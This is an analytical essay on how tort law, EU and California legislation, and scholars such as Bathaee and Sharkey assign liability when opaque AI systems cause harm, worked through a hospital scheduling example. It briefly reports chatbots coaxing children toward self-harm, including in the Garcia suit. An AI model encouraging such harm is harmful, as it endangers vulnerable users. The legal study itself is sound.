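Courts have long let some plaintiffs win even if they cannot explain exactly what went wrong. Under *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence from the accident. In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. Barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and the warehouse owner controlled this one. A plaintiff could make the same argument if a warehouse robot drove into a worker who was standing still. The argument would rarely work if a diagnostic program missed a tumour, because even a carefully developed program misses some.

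The requirement of control is hard to apply when several companies helped build the system. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), California's highest court relaxed it for a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not say who had hurt him, so the court expected the doctors and nurses to explain their conduct. Someone injured by a jointly built system could ask for the same treatment, though courts have been cautious about extending the case.

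The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further. It applies to software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and a court can order it to present that evidence in an understandable form. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes a defect.
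- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

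The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last comes closest to answering Bathaee, because opacity now helps the claimant. It builds on earlier decisions of the EU's highest court, which Mondaq's *Defective by design* summarises. In 2015 the court held that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. In 2017 it let national courts infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus.

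Grozdanovski, in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, objects that the EU's evidence rules mainly reveal whether a company followed technical standards. He argues that a fair trial also requires an explanation of why the system produced the harmful result. That requirement is too demanding for claimants, since a presumption is meant to let them win without such an explanation. The objection is stronger for defendants, who may need the explanation to rebut the presumption.

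The directive would not help Bathaee's investor, because it provides compensation only to individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used purely for professional purposes, loss of non-professional data, and the losses that follow from these. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. Some will miss that deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until a country does so, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

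A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. According to Kim, it included a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output, the link Bathaee thought a plaintiff could not prove. The EU has dropped the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over reviving such rules.

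California has taken a narrower step with Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell (2025), in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

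It is narrow because the section expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, the Senate clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence in September 2025. A developer whose program missed a tumour can still argue that the cancer was already untreatable, so the error made no difference. It can also argue that the doctor should have ordered another scan, or that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm. But it cannot argue that nobody is responsible because the program acted on its own.

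AB 316 therefore prevents a defendant from using the responsibility gap as an excuse, but it barely addresses Bathaee's causation argument. He worried that plaintiffs would be unable to prove their case, and the law does not presume causation or require anyone to keep a copy of the system. Courts may also find it difficult to separate the banned argument, that the system acted by itself, from permitted ones, such as that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, because both may rest on the same evidence.

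## Bathaee's sliding scale compared with strict and product liability

Bathaee rejects mandatory transparency standards and blanket strict liability largely because he thinks they would hold back useful technology and protect big companies from new competitors.

### Why he rejects transparency rules

Developers may be unable to meet a minimum transparency standard. Environmental regulators can cap how much of a chemical a factory releases, but there may be no known way to make a large neural network readable, and Bathaee suspects that networks will become harder to read as they improve. The standard would then ban better systems or tempt companies to evade it. Regulators would also be choosing between designs, which he thinks developers do better. Small companies would struggle with the cost of complying. He points to banking, where a founder needs permission from at least two regulators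 and may wait a year or more, and contrasts it with the technology companies that began in garages.

These are good objections to a rule that every network must be understandable. They are weaker against a rule that companies must keep test results, logs and a saved copy of each version, because a company can do that even with the most opaque network. Bathaee also allows for rules on careful design and on what a system may do.

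Selbst is more favourable to transparency rules. Courts usually adapt negligence law to a new technology as they get used to it, but he doubts they can do so with AI unless legislation requires systems to be interpretable and transparent. If he is right about negligence and Bathaee is right that some systems cannot be made transparent, people harmed by those systems need a rule that does not depend on fault.

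### Can anyone insure a black box?

Bathaee thinks strict liability makes sense only if developers can predict the harm they will have to pay for. Otherwise they cannot take precautions or buy the right amount of insurance. He says an ordinary manufacturer knows how often and how badly its products injure people, but the developer of a black box may not. A large company could survive an unexpected judgment, but a start-up might be too afraid of one to release anything.

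But insurers, like courts in negligence cases, can use a system's failure rate without predicting each failure. Suppose a scheduling program handles a million operations a year, and its record suggests that it will wrongly delay 20 patients, at an average cost of $500,000 each. The expected cost is $10 million, or $10 an operation, even if nobody can explain any of the errors.

The developer of IDx-DR, an autonomous AI program that checks for a diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and covers the doctors who use the program (Sharkey, *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, 2024). For his point about insurance, Bathaee cites *Todd v. Societe BIC* (1993), a case about a cigarette lighter. But the argument in the passage he quotes is that consumers can insure themselves more cheaply than courts can compensate them. It does not show that makers of unpredictable products are uninsurable.

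His argument is stronger for new products and for errors that happen at the same time. A new product has no track record, and an update can make an old record useless. If 500 hospitals use the same model, one bad update could delay care in all of them in the same week, just as trading programs can all sell at once. Insurers may charge high premiums or refuse cover, and an insurance market can take years to develop. According to Sharkey, insurers first sold cyberattack cover as an optional addition to general policies and only later as a separate product.

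Geistfeld (2026) raises a further objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, arguing that broad strict liability would make people pay for insurance that duplicates what they already have. A patient with health insurance would also pay for the hospital's or developer's liability insurance through the price of treatment. Strict liability might make AI safer and still leave patients worse off if the extra insurance cost more than the added safety was worth. Geistfeld's view may carry weight with judges because he leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

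A company that must pay for every harm has a reason to test more, restrict what its system can do, or delay a release, even if it can't foresee the exact error. Bathaee's worry about small companies is fair, but if a start-up goes bankrupt, its victims bear the loss. The Institute for Law and AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) discusses compulsory insurance for developers or users, similar to the car insurance drivers must have. That would protect victims but raise the cost of starting a company.

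### The sliding scale

Bathaee sets out his own proposal in a table with four boxes:

| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | The usual tests of intent and causation apply | Using a system without understanding it counts as evidence of intent and of what the user could foresee |
| Less supervision | Looser tests of intent and causation; liability for careless supervision | Broad liability; the creator or user bears the risks of opacity |

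When people closely supervise a transparent system, they can see how it decides and foresee what it will do. A court can therefore rely on the usual evidence, such as testimony and emails.

When a person supervises a black box, the court examines the decision to trust it. Bathaee's example is a financial institution that uses AI to appraise homes as security for mortgages, which then go into investments. If an appraisal is wrong, an investor who relied on it could recover by showing that the institution was unreasonable to trust the program, and would not have to explain how the program valued the house. The institution might, for example, have ignored an absurd valuation or never tested the program properly. If it kept using the program despite such problems, a court might find recklessness or wilful blindness, which can support a fraud claim.

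Much depends on what counts as supervision. An employee who approves a thousand appraisals a day is a supervisor in name only, but could still take the blame. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider proposes legislation to stop companies from using people this way to avoid liability.

For transparent systems that run with little supervision, Bathaee borrows from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employer who carelessly hires, trains or supervises an employee is liable for the consequences. Similarly, a court would decide whether the system's creator or user took reasonable care in designing, testing and monitoring it. For any autonomous system, he would also let plaintiffs prove negligence where the law now requires intent. The investors in his trading example could then win their case even though the designer never meant to deceive anyone.

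Bathaee's model for a black box that runs with little supervision is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit on the job. He traces the idea to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. Blackstone wrote that if a tavern's waiter sold bad wine that made a customer ill, the customer could sue the owner, because the owner had told the waiter to sell wine, even though he had not told him to serve that customer.

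Bathaee's explanation does not match his table. In the text, his third category is autonomous but supervised AI, and his fourth is autonomous and unsupervised AI, whether or not it is transparent. If a transparent program ran unsupervised, a court following the table would decide whether its owner took reasonable care, while a court following the text would decide only whether anyone should have used the program at all.

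His scale also depends on danger, a factor the table omits. He favours full vicarious liability for autonomous AI that performs medical procedures or trades in closely connected markets. In safer settings he would require proof of negligence, although using a black box without supervision might be enough to prove it. He refers throughout to the "creator or user" without saying which should pay.

Bathaee admits that vicarious liability in dangerous settings would be "functionally equivalent to a strict liability regime". He had rejected strict liability only as a blanket rule, so this doesn't flatly contradict his earlier position. But he accepts it where a black box does dangerous work, which is where an unpredictable, uninsurable and ruinous loss is most likely. His reason is that the creator or user chose to deploy something they could not predict. That is also true in safer settings, where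 he fears that strict liability would discourage useful products. Yet if a system rarely does much harm, compensating for it should cost little.

### Conceivability and foreseeability

Bathaee would also change proximate cause for unsupervised black boxes. A court would decide whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of letting a black box act by itself, rather than whether the particular harm was foreseeable. He then describes the question as "one of conceivability, not foreseeability", but this is a different test. Calo's hybrid car that poisons a household became conceivable as soon as he imagined it, though a careful carmaker might still have missed the danger. Taken literally, a conceivability test would remove almost every limit that proximate cause now places on liability.

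The first version is much closer to existing law. When Bathaee applies it to his trading program, he asks whether it was reasonable to let the program write its own tweets, and whether the risk was apparent or called for precautions. A court that requires only a foreseeable kind of harm would already ask much the same questions. The change would matter mainly in courts that examine the specific injury or the chain of events.

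Neither version helps a plaintiff trace a decision. Bathaee presents the test as a solution for conduct-nexus causation too, but he discusses only proximate cause and offers no new rule for reliance or standing. The investor who bought shares because of a sham research project might even be worse off under his scale, because that investor used the black box, and users bear the risks of opacity under the table. A court could decide that anyone who invests through an opaque program must accept being unable to prove reliance, and the company that lied would escape liability.

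### Other forms of strict liability

*Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014) proposed strict liability for driverless cars. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019), courts would infer liability from a bad outcome when nobody could establish fault, and would in effect run an insurance scheme. Vladeck expected this to be cheaper and more predictable than searching for fault, and he considered making the cars legal persons with compulsory insurance. The approach is easier to apply to car crashes, which are plainly accidents, than to hospital deaths, where the patient may have died of the illness and a court must still decide whether the AI made a mistake.

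In *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, Chan (2022) proposes treating doctors, hospitals and the makers of medical AI as one enterprise that is strictly liable to patients. Patients would not have to work out which of them was responsible, and all three would have a strong reason to take care. However, a careful doctor could end up paying for a mistake that only the manufacturer could have prevented. In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects that such proposals stretch tort law's principles too far.

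Erdélyi and Erdélyi also reject strict liability, which they consider too punitive. They want the AI industry to pay at least part of the cost of a guarantee fund to compensate people whose claims would be hopeless or extremely difficult in court. A fund pays victims without a long search for fault, but it gives companies little reason to be careful if they all contribute the same amount regardless of their safety records.

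Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, supports strict liability only for now. He thinks the law should treat an occupation as a profession if it requires subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and provides an essential service. AI developers nearly meet the first two criteria, but he did not think society yet depended on them as it depends on doctors. Once it does, he would apply a malpractice standard where experts disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they agree. Under a malpractice standard, jurors compare a developer's work with customary practice and cannot decide that the custom itself is unreasonable. That protects developers who make hard choices, but if they all skip an important test, someone harmed by the omission may have no claim.

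### Product liability after *Garcia*

Sharkey would make product liability the main framework. Courts would hold the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, meaning the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. She says this avoids the black box problem because a court only has to compare what a user and a developer could have done, without attributing each output to one party.

That comparison can still be difficult. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court considered whether companies that made equipment without asbestos had to warn about asbestos parts that others would add. According to Sharkey, the majority and the dissent both looked for the cheapest cost avoider, but the majority chose the equipment makers and the dissent chose the makers of the parts.

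Product liability also depends on foreseeability more than the label "strict" suggests. A design is usually defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks at an acceptable cost. Sharkey accepts that this test resembles negligence. Bathaee's objection could therefore apply if a developer argued that nobody could have foreseen the risk, although the "kind of harm" reply would also be available.

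Plaintiffs also need technical evidence. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a patient sued over an operation with the da Vinci surgical robot and lost. Chan notes that the court barred a doctor experienced in robotic surgery from testifying because he did not know enough about how the robot worked.

A product liability plaintiff must first show that the AI is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Because this was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, the judge did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The defendants agreed to settle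 in January 2026. Abungu cites *Garcia* as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI as a product.

The judge's distinction resembles one from a 2023 case about social media addiction. A federal judge in California compared individual platform features with physical products, and let claims over missing parental and screen-time controls go ahead. Software that assigns operating rooms should be easier to treat as a product than a chatbot, because a schedule doesn't express ideas. But Ramakrishnan lists several activities that product liability may not cover, including a developer's use of a model inside its own company.

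Sharkey hopes that lawsuits will also reveal new risks before regulators know enough to write good rules, as they have revealed drug side effects that appear only after many people take the drug. Settlements limit this benefit because companies often keep the evidence confidential. Anat Lior, a law professor, told the Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025) that most AI injury disputes settle before a court decides them. These settlements also make it hard to test Lior's (2024) claim in *Holding AI Accountable* that existing tort doctrines have held up well against AI.

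### Objective standards and a mixture of rules

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the fact that AI programs do not have intentions as people do. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people behind it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. They add that replacing a human with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care. This answers Bathaee's argument about intent well, but it helps less with causation, because a court must still decide which consequences were foreseeable.

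Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, think scholars have exaggerated the black box problem. They argue that in cases involving self-driving cars and chatbots, courts can judge the defendant's conduct or the product's design without knowing how the AI reached its decision. They think the harder problem is that no single rule suits every use of AI, so negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern some uses. This avoids forcing a chatbot and a surgical robot into the same category, but lawyers will argue over which rule applies before they argue about what happened.

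### One delayed operation under each rule

In Abungu's hospital example, an AI scheduling agent wrongly gives low priority to a heart patient in critical condition, and the patient dies. Suppose the hospital licensed the agent from a developer, nobody reviewed its decisions, and a prompt operation would probably have saved the patient.

If a human clerk had carelessly made the same mistake, the hospital would have had to pay. Because an agent made it, the family must prove that the people who built or used the agent were careless, unless a court adopts a different rule. Under almost every rule, the family must also prove that the agent made an error and that the delay caused the death. The table shows what else they would need.

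| Rule | Who would pay | What else the family must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The hospital, the developer or both | Carelessness, and a foreseeable kind of harm |
| Bathaee's sliding scale | The hospital or the developer; he does not say which | Probably only that the agent was an unsupervised black box and that the harm was a conceivable result |
| Vladeck | Probably the developer, or the agent's own insurance | Nothing about fault |
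| Chan | The hospital, the developer and any doctors involved | That the rule covers scheduling as well as diagnosis |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | The guarantee fund | That an ordinary claim would be hopeless or extremely difficult |
| Choi | The developer | For now, nothing about fault; later, work below professional custom or reasonable care |
| Sharkey | Whoever could have prevented the death most cheaply | A defective design or an inadequate warning |
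| Ayres and Balkin | The hospital, the developer or both | Failure to meet the standard of care that would apply to a human scheduler, or careless design or training |
| Abraham and Sharkey | Depends on the rule for hospital scheduling | Depends on the same choice |

Strict liability would not solve every problem of proof. If the patient had only a 40% chance of survival with a prompt operation, the family could not show that the delay probably caused the death. They would usually lose even against a strictly liable defendant, though some states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival.

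The developer might also rely on its contract with the hospital to defend a negligence claim. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, in which the licence for heart-screening software made the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court held that the software's developer therefore owed no duty of care on those matters. A similar licence could leave the hospital as the only realistic defendant, even though the patient never agreed to the licence terms.

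Under product liability, the family would need to identify a better design. They could argue that the agent should have alerted a doctor whenever it moved a critical patient down the list. The developer could add that alert cheaply for every hospital. An expert could show that the alert would have caught this mistake without having to explain why the network made it.
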